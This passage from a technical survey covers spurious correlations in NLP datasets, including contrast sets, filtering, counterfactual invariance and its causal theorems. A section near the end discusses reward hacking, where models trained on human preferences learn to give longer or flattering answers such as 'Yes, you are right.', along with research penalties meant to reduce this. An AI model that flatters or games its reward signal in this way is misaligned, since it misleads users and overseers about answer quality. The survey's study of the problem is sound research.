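Edits can also serve for testing, and here the record is better. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test examples for ten datasets. The experts were in most cases the people who had built the dataset. They took an example $x$ from the test set and changed it slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. Formally, a contrast set is a sample from

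$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\},$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$, $d$ is a distance between texts and $\epsilon$ a small number. In practice nobody computed a distance, and the experts judged what counted as a small change. They worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits would not target the quirks of one system. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples.

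Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original.

| Dataset | Task | Edited examples per set | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
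| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English treebanks | Attachment of prepositional phrases | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Scores are accuracies, except on DROP, where they measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Edited examples might simply be harder, so the researchers took the test themselves on four datasets, each answering only examples written by others. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 6.8 on Quoref, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. The model's score fell by 15.1 points on Quoref, so greater difficulty could explain a good part of that drop but almost none of the drop on IMDb.

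Consistency would be lower than accuracy even if a model's errors on original and edited examples were independent. With one edit per original, it would then equal the model's accuracy on the originals multiplied by its accuracy on the edits. For IMDb this product is 79%, close to the observed 77.8%. For the treebanks it is 30%, but the parser reached only 17.3%, so it was more likely to be wrong on an edited sentence when it had been right on the original. This would happen if the parser chose an attachment from the verb, the noun and the preposition, and made little use of the rest of the phrase. It would then attach *with* in *demanded talks with* the same way whether the next words were *local US commanders* or *great urgency*, and would be right in only one of the two cases.

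Low consistency is evidence that a model has not learned the task, but high consistency does not prove that it has, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that it applies to any test set. Huang and colleagues have doubts about edited training data, but they too recommend edits for evaluation.

### When edits remove a correlation

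The competency paper asks what a set of edited examples must be like for a word to carry no information about the label. It imagines an editor who draws an example from a biased dataset, changes it and labels the result. Two quantities describe the edits to a given word $i$, both taken over the edited texts that contain the word:

- the edit sensitivity $s_i$, which is the probability that the edit changed the label;
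- $e_i$, the probability that the editor inserted the word, so that the original did not contain it.

Let $x_i'$ stand for the presence of the word in the edited text and $y'$ for the new label being 1. Proposition 1 of Gardner and colleagues assumes that the features $x_i$, the insertions $e_i$ and the sensitivities $s_i$ are independent of one another for all words. Under this assumption,

$$p_e(y' \mid x_i') = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{if and only if}\quad r_i = 0 \ \text{ or } \ s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ or } \ e_i = 1,$$

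where $r_i$ is the rejection probability from the model of annotator bias.

To see why, consider the label before the edit. In a share $1 - e_i$ of the texts that now contain the word, it was there already, and the probability of label 1 was $1/(2 - r_i)$. In the remaining share $e_i$ the original lacked the word, and the probability was 1/2, because the rejections in the model act only on texts that have the word. The original label was therefore 1 with probability

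$$a_i = \frac{1 - e_i}{2 - r_i} + \frac{e_i}{2}.$$

The edit reverses the label with probability $s_i$ and otherwise leaves it, so $p_e(y' \mid x_i') = a_i(1 - s_i) + (1 - a_i)s_i$. Rearranging gives

$$p_e(y' \mid x_i') - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - e_i)(1 - 2s_i)\left(\frac{1}{2 - r_i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The last factor is the skew in the original data, and the other two determine how much of it remains. The product is zero only if one of the factors is zero, which gives the three conditions.

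If $r_i = 0$, the word was unbiased from the start. If $e_i = 1$, every occurrence of the word in the edited data is new, so editors have deleted it wherever it appeared before. If this held for every word, an edited text would share no words with its original. Gardner and colleagues dismiss this condition as impractical for language. The remaining condition is $s_i = 1/2$, which means that half of the edited texts containing the word should have changed their label.

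Suppose that 70 of 100 reviews containing the word "Paris" are positive, which corresponds to an $r_i$ of about 0.57, and that editors always leave the word in place, so $e_i = 0$. The table shows the share of positive labels among reviews containing "Paris" after one edit to each review.

| Edits that change the label | Edited set alone | Originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
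| Half | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If every edit changes the label, the 70 positive reviews become negative and the 30 negative ones become positive. The edited set alone has the opposite bias, but the original and edited sets together have 100 positive reviews out of 200. Gardner and colleagues' advice to change the label about half the time therefore applies when people use the edited set by itself. Kaushik and colleagues trained on both sets and asked for every edit to change the label, which is the right choice for words that stay in place.

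*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* follows the same plan with language models as editors. GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise of pairs with suspicious hypotheses, such as those containing "nobody is", and two models had to approve each result. The edits kept the hypotheses and turned contradictions into entailments, so the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" fell from 1.00 to 0.50 in the original and edited pairs combined. The preprint equates 0.50 with chance, although NLI has three labels. Because the edits never produced neutral pairs, a model can still infer from "nobody is" that a pair isn't neutral.

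Further training a small classifier, ELECTRA-Small, on such pairs raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but adding fresh samples of the original data in each round of training kept it at 88.4%. The same procedure produced the training and test edits, so part of the gain in consistency may come from the classifier learning how GPT-5-mini edits a premise.

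Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of language can satisfy their independence assumptions, and they offer the proposition as a guideline. The assumptions fail, for example, when people edit sentiment. An editor will insert "amazing" to make a negative review positive and delete it to make a positive review negative, so whether the word appears in the edited text depends on the new label. If all the edits worked like this, every edited text with "amazing" would be positive, and adding the originals could not bring the share of positive texts among those with the word down to one half. The edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected follow this pattern. "Great", "good", "best" and "amazing" were among the words most often inserted to make a review positive, and "bad", "worst" and "waste" were among those most often removed. Words that the editors did not change, such as "romantic"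 and "horror", stopped predicting the label once the original and edited reviews were combined.

Editing can break the label's correlations with words that editors consider irrelevant to it, such as "horror", but it leaves or strengthens its correlations with words they use to change it, such as "amazing". This is enough under the causal view, because "amazing" expresses sentiment and "horror" only names a genre. Under the competency definition, the remaining correlations are spurious too.

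### Edits to BoolQ and IMDb

Gardner and colleagues tested their proposition on the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb. For BoolQ, each feature was the presence of a word in the question. Many words in the original questions appeared with the answer "yes" more often than chance would explain, but almost all words in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. The median edit sensitivity over words was 0.429. By the formula above, a word with that sensitivity keeps at most about a seventh of its skew, so a share of 0.7 would fall to at most about 0.53. For IMDb, the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word because the editors always reversed the sentiment, and the plots of edited and original reviews looked the same.

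Both observations agree with the theory, but neither is a strong test of it. The BoolQ contrast set has only 339 edited questions. A word that occurs 50 times must appear with the same answer about 64% of the time to cross even a lenient threshold of $z = 1.96$, so the test could miss moderate skews. The mean sensitivity was also lower than the median, at 0.348 with a standard deviation of 0.274, which means that for many words the edits rarely changed the answer. BoolQ also has more "yes" than "no" answers overall, so the proportion of "yes" answers for an ordinary question word will be above 0.5 even if the word has no bias of its own.

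For IMDb, the formula predicts that a word left in place by the edits will switch to favoring the opposite label, for example moving from 0.7 to 0.3. If about as many words favor each label, the plot will look the same after they all switch. The lack of visible change is therefore compatible with a reversal for words like "horror" and no change for words like "amazing". Checking this would require tracking individual words.

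### Sensitivity of Boolean functions

"Sensitivity" has an older, related meaning in the theory of Boolean functions, which take a string of $d$ zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and the sensitivity of the function is the largest such number over all inputs. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1. A function that returns 1 when the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise, has sensitivity $d$, because every flip changes the output. Classifying sentiment by a single word resembles the first function, but if meaning depends on interactions among many words, as the competency view holds, the correct function is closer to the second.

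Gardner and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets do not determine how sensitive the correct function is to small changes in its input. The labels of two inputs that differ in one bit show whether that bit affects the output, but a random sample hardly ever contains such a pair. Among 1,000 random strings of 30 bits, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.014. A learner biased toward simple functions can therefore fit the data with a function that is less sensitive than the correct one. Edited examples supply the missing pairs and so rule out some of these simple functions.

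They add that nobody has a precise measure of sensitivity for a sample of natural language. Other researchers have estimated it by generating the neighbours with a language model. That may work for the task, but it doesn't help find artifacts, because the generated text can fill the gaps that the annotators left.

### Filtering

Filtering discards examples instead of adding them. The paper on SWAG, a commonsense benchmark, introduced adversarial filtering, in which dataset builders run a model on the examples and discard those it solves easily. AFLite, a later version that needs less computation, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they label each held-out example correctly. It then removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process.

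Dataset Cartography (2020) records the probability that a model gives to the correct label after each pass through the training data, and calls an example "ambiguous" if this probability varies a great deal. Models trained on the ambiguous part of SNLI generalized better than models trained on the whole dataset. Gardner and colleagues ran the z-test on that part, with its labels balanced, and on a random sample of the same size, so the test had the same power on both and unequal power does not explain the difference they found. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words with a significant skew, and the improvement extended to words with only a slight skew. This result does not establish that the loss of these correlations caused the better generalization, because ambiguous examples differ from the others in many ways.

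Filtering can only balance a dataset using examples already in it. If 90 of 100 reviews containing "amazing" are positive, the largest balanced subset keeps only 20 of the 100. If every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, balancing removes all of them, and a model trained on the remaining data learns nothing about the phrase. For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to discard whole examples because of one feature.

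Generating new data before filtering avoids part of this problem. Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write NLI pairs and rejected those that would increase the z-statistics of suspect features. Models trained on the resulting versions of SNLI and MultiNLI did better on a range of difficult test sets than models trained on the original data. The filter only checks a list of suspect features, so it misses shortcuts that aren't on the list.

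### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky see filtering as an arms race. Benchmark builders filter their data against the best current model, developers train a larger model that solves the benchmark within a year or two, and the builders start again with a stronger filter. Early models scored 59% on SWAG, 47% on its successor HellaSWAG and 79% on WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. By 2022 the best scores were 86%, 93% and 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute the rise to models learning ever subtler correlations. The scores alone can't show this, because better commonsense reasoning would also have raised them.

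Their main argument does not depend on these scores. In the toy dataset of four phrases from the previous section, no single word predicts the label, but a model can still get every phrase right by memorizing pairs of words. It then has to guess the label for *good* alone, so balancing the words has not forced it to learn what "not" means.

The obvious remedy would be to balance pairs too, and a second toy dataset shows what this costs. It defines the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1:

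| Input | Label in the original data | Label in the added example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original data are balanced for single bits, since each value of each bit occurs once with each label, and a model can learn the function from the two bits together. Balancing the pairs requires adding a copy of every input with the opposite label. Each input then has both labels equally often, so no model can do better than guessing.

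Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a good compromise exists between balancing single words and balancing every combination, and how a filter would find it. The toy datasets show that a good dataset cannot be defined as a balanced one, because both a useful dataset and a useless one can be balanced, depending on which combinations one counts as features.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a compromise would be desirable. Writers leave out most of what they expect readers to know, so readers need default assumptions. A reader asked in 2022 who the president of the United States is would have said Joe Biden, but the answer is Donald Trump if the context is the year 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is the first season of *The West Wing*. Without a default, the reader could not answer the question unless given a context. It is also sensible to assume, with some exceptions, that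 a person who gets a gift is happy and that an elephant is taller than a zebra. A dataset in which gifts pleased and annoyed people equally often would teach a model that getting a gift is unrelated to mood. They hold that inferring the most probable context is part of understanding language, so a model should learn these correlations and also learn when to override them.

This objection is stronger for training sets than for tests. Gardner and colleagues want a test in which the word "amazing" is not enough to predict the label, and someone can build such a test without wanting models to forget what the word usually implies. The objection does apply to tests of commonsense knowledge, because they should measure whether models know such defaults.

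Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, which can improve generalization, and that filtering makes datasets smaller and training cheaper. They also acknowledge that default assumptions can mislead, as when people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the country's largest commercial city. They make an exception for social bias, where they accept balancing as a goal but still consider it a limited tool. A correlation between gender and profession may be true of the training text, for example, but there is reason to keep a translation system from using it as a default.

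In place of balancing, they recommend more training text with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes the meaning of a word. They would also let models abstain or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence *To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought*. A reader cannot tell from this whether the writer liked the film, but the classifier answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence, and methods for tracing its decision pointed to "great" or "surprise". When a model has to choose between two labels, there is no penalty for using such a cue. They present this as one illustration and do not claim to have measured how common the problem is.

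Schwartz and Stanovsky's most far-reaching suggestion was to stop training models on large task-specific datasets for tasks on which models already scored close to humans. They proposed putting the effort into building large test sets instead. Models would be prompted with a handful of solved examples (few-shot prompting) or with only an instruction (zero-shot prompting). Prompting need not change the model's parameters, so the model has little opportunity to learn the habits of one dataset's annotators.

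Most people now use large language models this way, and a model that hasn't been trained specifically on SNLI is less likely to associate "cat" with contradiction. But Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that correlations could still enter through pretraining or through the examples in the prompt. Context did turn out to be a source in the agent experiment described at the start, where the correlations came from a memory of earlier tasks included in the model's input. Prompting also doesn't change the test sets, so artifacts like those in TruthfulQA remain.

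## Counterfactual invariance: changes that should not alter a prediction

Balancing a dataset changes what a model can learn from it, but does not specify how the model should behave. One can also specify the behaviour directly. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food", whatever the correlations in its training data. Developers were already running such checks, known as stress tests, but had no theory of what a model gains by passing them until *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provided one.

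They write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the label and $f$ for the predictor, and add a variable $Z$ for information that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine. $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

with exceptions only on a set of texts that has probability zero. Gardner and colleagues' definition is a condition on the data, while this one is a condition on the model, and the two can disagree about the same word. Invariance also has to hold for each text separately. A model that changes its answer on one review in fifty violates it, even if the changes cancel out on average.

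### Splitting the text by cause and effect

A change in $Z$ usually affects only part of a text. Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts:

- $X_Z^\perp$, which $Z$ does not affect;
- $X_Y^\perp$, which $Z$ may affect but which has no causal connection with the label;
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which has a causal connection with both.

The parts are useful because a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends only on $X_Z^\perp$. They need not correspond to particular words, and nobody has to identify them in practice.

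How the label relates to these parts depends on whether the text causes the label (the causal direction) or the label causes the text (the anti-causal direction). Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review gets is causal, because visitors read the review before they vote. If $Z$ is the review's sentiment, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Predicting the star rating of a film review is anti-causal, because the reviewer writes the text to explain an opinion of the film. If $Z$ is the genre, replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, who is known for romances, should not change the predicted rating.

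In both cases, $Y$ and $Z$ can be associated for reasons unrelated to the text, such as confounding or selection. Confounding occurs if, for example, book buyers both write more positive reviews and give more helpful votes than clothes buyers, which makes sentiment and helpfulness correlate. Selection occurs when an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both $Y$ and $Z$. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with high ratings in the dataset, even if it isn't among films in general. A model trained on this data can use anything in the text that reveals the genre to help predict ratings.

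Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^\perp, Z,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, once $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect are known, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label. The helpfulness example may not meet this condition. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and readers may find the detail useful. Detail then belongs to $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, and a predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore it. Whether that is desirable is, in their view, for the analyst to judge.

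### Conditions that data can test

We never observe what a reviewer would have written about the same product in a different mood, so we cannot tell from ordinary data whether a predictor is invariant. But we can test whether its predictions are statistically independent of $Z$, and Theorem 3.2 of the paper states which kind of independence an invariant predictor must satisfy.

| Direction | Further assumptions | An invariant predictor's output must be |
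|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | None | Independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label |
| Text causes label | No selection; confounding allowed | Independent of $Z$ over all examples |
| Text causes label | No confounding; selection allowed; association purely spurious | Independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label |

To see why the direction matters, suppose 80 of 100 horror film reviews are positive and 40 of 100 romantic comedy reviews are positive. A predictor that gets every rating right answers "positive" for 80% of the horror reviews and 40% of the others, so its output depends on the genre. Among reviews with the same rating, it gives the same answer for both genres, so it meets the condition for the anti-causal direction. To answer "positive" equally often for both genres, it would have to get at least 40 of the 200 reviews wrong.

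When the label is helpful votes, the right condition is that a predictor's scores are independent of sentiment over all examples. Suppose that product type affects both sentiment and votes, so that positive reviews tend to get more votes, and that remarks about sizing attract votes but are unrelated to sentiment. A predictor that uses only these remarks gives positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores. Among reviews with many votes, however, the negative ones more often contain remarks about sizing, because positive reviews are more likely to get many votes without them. The predictor correctly gives those negative reviews higher scores on average, so independence within each label fails.

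The theorem gives no condition for a text-causes-label dataset that has both confounding and selection. It also assumes that $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ have no common cause. In real reviews, customers who complain about sizing are often unhappy, so remarks about sizing would correlate with sentiment. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation, and expect their method to discard more information than necessary when it fails.

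Both conditions were already known in fairness research. If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, independence over all examples is called demographic parity, independence within each label is called equalized odds, and counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness. These criteria usually conflict. On this account, the causal structure of the data determines whether demographic parity or equalized odds follows from counterfactual fairness.

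### Independence without invariance

A predictor can meet the required independence condition and still be far from invariant. For example, each review might carry one of two marks at random, with half the reviews about shoes and half about hats. A classifier could label shoe reviews positive if they carry the first mark and hat reviews positive if they carry the second. It would label half the reviews with each mark positive, so its output would be independent of the mark, but changing any review's mark would reverse its prediction.

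Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and describe them as about the best that observational data allows. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on the probability that a prediction stays the same when $Z$ changes. In their example, $Z$ is binary, and a binary output is 0 with probability $p$ whatever the value of $Z$. Depending on the unobserved causal mechanism, the probability that the output stays the same can be anything from $|1 - 2p|$ to 1. At $p = 0.5$, the range is 0 to 1. If the classifier gives one answer 90% of the time, at least 80% of its predictions must be stable, but this guarantee depends on the lopsided output and not on independence alone.

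They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by $Z$, so if $Z$ affects every variable, an invariant predictor must give the same output for every input. This would be a serious problem for attributes such as sex or race, which may affect nearly everything recorded about a person.

"Almost all" has a technical meaning here, though, and excludes models with special structure. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which $X$ is $2Z$ plus a random 0 or 1. $Z$ affects $X$ but not whether $X$ is odd or even, so a predictor can use whether $X$ is odd or even without depending on $Z$. Many edits to text have this kind of structure. If $Z$ only determines which actor a review names, a predictor can ignore the name and use everything else. The result is more worrying when $Z$ is something like sentiment,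 which can affect any word.

### Penalties that match the causal structure

Veitch and colleagues use the independence conditions to train models. Their method needs a record of $Z$ for each training example, or of something that stands in for it, but no edited examples of the kind that Kaushik and colleagues paid for. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss. When the condition is independence over all examples and $Z$ is binary, the model minimizes

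$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z = 0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z = 1)\big).$$

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, called the marginal penalty. When independence is required within each label, the conditional penalty computes the same distance separately for the examples with each label and adds the results. In the horror example, a perfect predictor would have no conditional penalty but a substantial marginal one.

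### What the theory promises about new data

Removing a model's dependence on $Z$ should help when the model is used on data in which $Z$ and the label are related differently than in training. Veitch and colleagues make this precise for pairs of datasets they call causally compatible, which have the same causal structure and the same proportion of each label, and may differ only in confounding or selection. For example, books may be rare in the training data and common in use. They prove that, among invariant predictors, the one with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss on the new one (Theorem 4.2).

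The reason is clearest when the label causes the text. The best invariant predictor estimates the label from $X_Z^\perp$. Confounding and selection do not change how often each value of $X_Z^\perp$ occurs among texts with a given label, and the label proportions are the same by assumption, so by Bayes' rule the best estimate is the same in both datasets. When the text causes the label, the theorem requires a purely spurious association and either no confounding or no selection. If there is confounding, the effects of the text and the confounder on the label must also be additive. If they interact, the relation between $X_Z^\perp$ and the label can differ between the datasets, and no amount of training data from the first is enough to learn the relation in the second.

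These guarantees require exact invariance, which the penalties cannot ensure, and they compare invariant predictors only with each other. Theorem 4.4 compares them with predictors that use $Z$, which can sometimes have a lower worst-case loss over all compatible datasets. Suppose that reviews contain a certain phrase exactly when the rating is high and the film is a comedy. In every compatible dataset, the phrase guarantees a high rating, but an invariant predictor has to ignore it because its presence depends on the genre. If the association is purely spurious, no such phrase exists. The invariant predictor then has the lowest worst-case loss, as long as every value of $Z$ that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

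### Experiments on reviews and inference

To test the penalties against true counterfactuals, Veitch and colleagues needed a $Z$ that they could change without side effects. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry and attached one of two meaningless endings to very common words, for instance turning "the" into "thexxxxx". (The other marked word is "a" according to the main text and "and" according to the appendix.) $Z$ was the choice of ending, and the label $Y$ was whether the review gave a high star rating. They selected reviews so that $Y$ and $Z$ agreed only 30% of the time, which made the endings predictive. The rating causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory.

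They trained BERT with each penalty at many strengths, then swapped the endings and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. That loss is expected because, in this dataset, a classifier whose answers are fully independent of $Z$ can be right at most 80% of the time. The experiment also suggests that the gap between independence and invariance need not be large in practice. Training does not favor a pattern like the one with shoes and hats, since it would not help to predict the label.

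In two further experiments, the $Z$ to be ignored was sentiment, with the star rating as a stand-in. One classifier predicted whether readers found a review helpful, a label caused by the text. The other predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", a label that causes the text. As a stress test, the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both experiments, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions more stable. The marginal penalty made the tag classifier more sensitive to the swaps than using no penalty, so a wrong guess about the causal direction can make predictions less stable.

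They also varied the correlation between sentiment and label in the test data. Models without a penalty lost accuracy quickly as the correlation moved away from its training value of 0.3 on their scale. At 0.8, the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked.

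This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the researchers altered the data to satisfy those assumptions. They created confounding in the helpfulness data by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. They created selection in the other dataset by discarding reviews until the correlation had the desired strength.

MultiNLI contains an unplanned correlation between negation words and the contradiction label. Veitch and colleagues let $Z$ indicate whether the hypothesis contains one of a small set of negation words, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and $Z$. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst of these groups and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model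 gave every pair the same label, so its predictions were perfectly invariant but useless.

### Does the text cause the label?

The choice of penalty depends on the direction of causation, which is often unclear for annotated text. Veitch and colleagues treat MultiNLI as anti-causal because the crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose a similar general rule in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*. If somebody produced the output based on the input, or the input based on the output, the one that came first is normally the cause. They classify review sentiment as anti-causal, and tasks such as summarization and grammatical tagging as causal.

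Under this rule, the same task can be causal or anti-causal, depending on how the data were collected. If a writer states the intent behind a message before writing it, predicting intent is anti-causal, but if other people read the message and label it, the task is causal. In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators chose a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came before the question. In Natural Questions, people had typed the questions into a search engine, and the answers came later. Jin and colleagues note that researchers often merge such datasets without considering causal direction. Neither of the two penalties would then be right for all the data.

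Eisenstein, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, published a model a year later in which the text causes the sentiment. He calls the distinction between this and the reverse direction "somewhat vexed", because the writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have had to read the text to find it. He chose this direction for the sake of exposition and does not claim that it is right for all sentiment data.

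The causal direction between text and label also determines what the counterfactual is. In the example of the woman selling bamboo sticks, the hypothesis is that she is not taking money. If the text causes the label, the counterfactual is the same sentence without "not", and a model that is invariant to negation will mislabel one of the two. If the label causes the text, the counterfactual is whatever a worker would have written to contradict the premise without using negation, perhaps that the woman is giving her sticks away. That sentence is still a contradiction, and a good model should label it as one. It is therefore reasonable to require invariance to negation on MultiNLI only under this second, anti-causal reading, and a stress test that only deletes "not" does not test for it.

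Even that reading fits only half of the input, because the premise existed before the worker saw any label. The condition for the anti-causal case still follows if the premise does not influence whether the worker uses negation, but some premises surely make negation more likely than others do.

### Reward models and open-ended answers

Recent work applies the idea to the training of large language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the language model learns to produce them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added MMD penalties to reward models for Llama-3 8B, where $Z$ was the length of the answer, a flattering phrase, a concept mentioned in a review or a demographic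 group.

To test for flattery, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty, and 19.78% with the conditional penalty, which was applied separately to preferred and rejected answers.

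Their causal diagram implies the marginal penalty, and they added the conditional one for practical reasons. The conditional penalty did better because of how they built the data. They first fixed which answer was preferred and then attached the phrase, so the label came before $Z$. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% were preferred, so a reward model that scored only correctness would give those answers higher scores on average. Only the marginal penalty discourages this, as in the horror example. The result therefore supports the theory of Veitch and colleagues, but not their diagram for this case.

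On the other tasks, neither penalty was consistently better. For film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy well below the ordinary reward model's, while the marginal penalty raised accuracy. The marginal penalty also gave the lowest average score for demographic discrimination.

Length has received the most attention. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the causal from the non-causal factors in a reward model's internal representation. On mathematical problems, the reward model's average score hardly varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Similar averages across groups, like the independence conditions, do not establish that padding a given answer would leave its score unchanged.

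Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by editing the prompts in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A chatbot's answers to a pair will differ in wording even if it treats both people alike. The researchers therefore require the distribution of advice, assumptions and tone to be the same, and use reward scores as a stand-in for these.

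The reward model was itself sensitive to the edits. It scored an identical answer higher under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and higher under the "male" prompt in 73.8%. This preference does not affect the training method, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers slightly higher under the prompt they were written for, which rewards the language model for treating the groups differently.

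Demir and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on text without references to people, then found that ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but less invariant. They tried four remedies, and a panel of three language models that judged the substance and tone of the answers gave the best ratings to one that used pairs of prompts with different demographic words. This method took the answers to one prompt, swapped the demographic words, and scored them under the other prompt alongside the answers written for it. It then penalized any difference between the two average scores. All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Agreement among the judges was only fair after correcting for chance, and two sets of answers with equal average scores could still give different advice.

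One remedy trained the model to give similar next-word probabilities under both prompts, which is close to the original definition. It worked well for yes/no decisions about people who differed only in race or gender, but much less well for open-ended answers, which began alike under the two prompts and then diverged. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, one model trained this way told a black user, but not a white one, to look to black-led financial institutions and churches.

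Some people would consider that advice helpful, and the definition cannot determine whether they are right, because it takes the choice of $Z$ as given. Demir and colleagues had to make this choice for every pair of prompts. Under a policy developed with domain experts, a language model labelled 1,737 pairs as requiring the same answer and 379 as requiring different ones, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Demir and colleagues accept either approach for the other 466, which include requests for advice before a blind date. They call these labels contestable and plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their own view as the ground truth.

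## A small grammar in which the two definitions disagree

The z-test for competency problems requires no judgment about what a word means, but counterfactual invariance requires someone to choose what should not matter. Eisenstein examined how the two conditions are related using an example small enough to calculate by hand. The condition behind competency problems, which he calls "marginally uninformative input features" (UIF), holds if each feature, taken alone, is statistically independent of the label. UIF is slightly more general than the original definition because the labels need not be equally common. If 60% of the reviews in a dataset are positive, UIF requires that 60% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive too.

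### The sentences and the grammar

The task is a simple form of targeted sentiment analysis, in which a model identifies both what a text is about (the target, $Z$) and the attitude it expresses (the sentiment, $Y$). Every sentence has three parts. $X_1$ is the subject, such as *the pizza*. $X_2$ is a copula, or linking verb, either plain (*was*) or negated (*wasn't* or *was the furthest possible thing from*). $X_3$ is an adjective phrase, such as *delicious* or *disappointing*.

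Eisenstein assumes that the text causes both labels. The target depends only on the subject, and the sentiment depends only on the copula and the adjective. Replacing *the pizza* with *the sushi* therefore never changes the sentiment.

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates the sentences. It starts with the symbol S and keeps replacing symbols with other symbols or with words until only words are left. Each symbol has a list of possible replacements whose probabilities add up to 1, and the choice among them does not depend on the neighboring symbols. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

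| Symbol | Replacement | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Pizza, Positive | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | |
| S | Sushi, Negative | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | |
| S | Pizza, Negative | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | |
| S | Sushi, Positive | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | |
| Positive | Plain copula, positive adjective | $\beta_+$ | was delicious |
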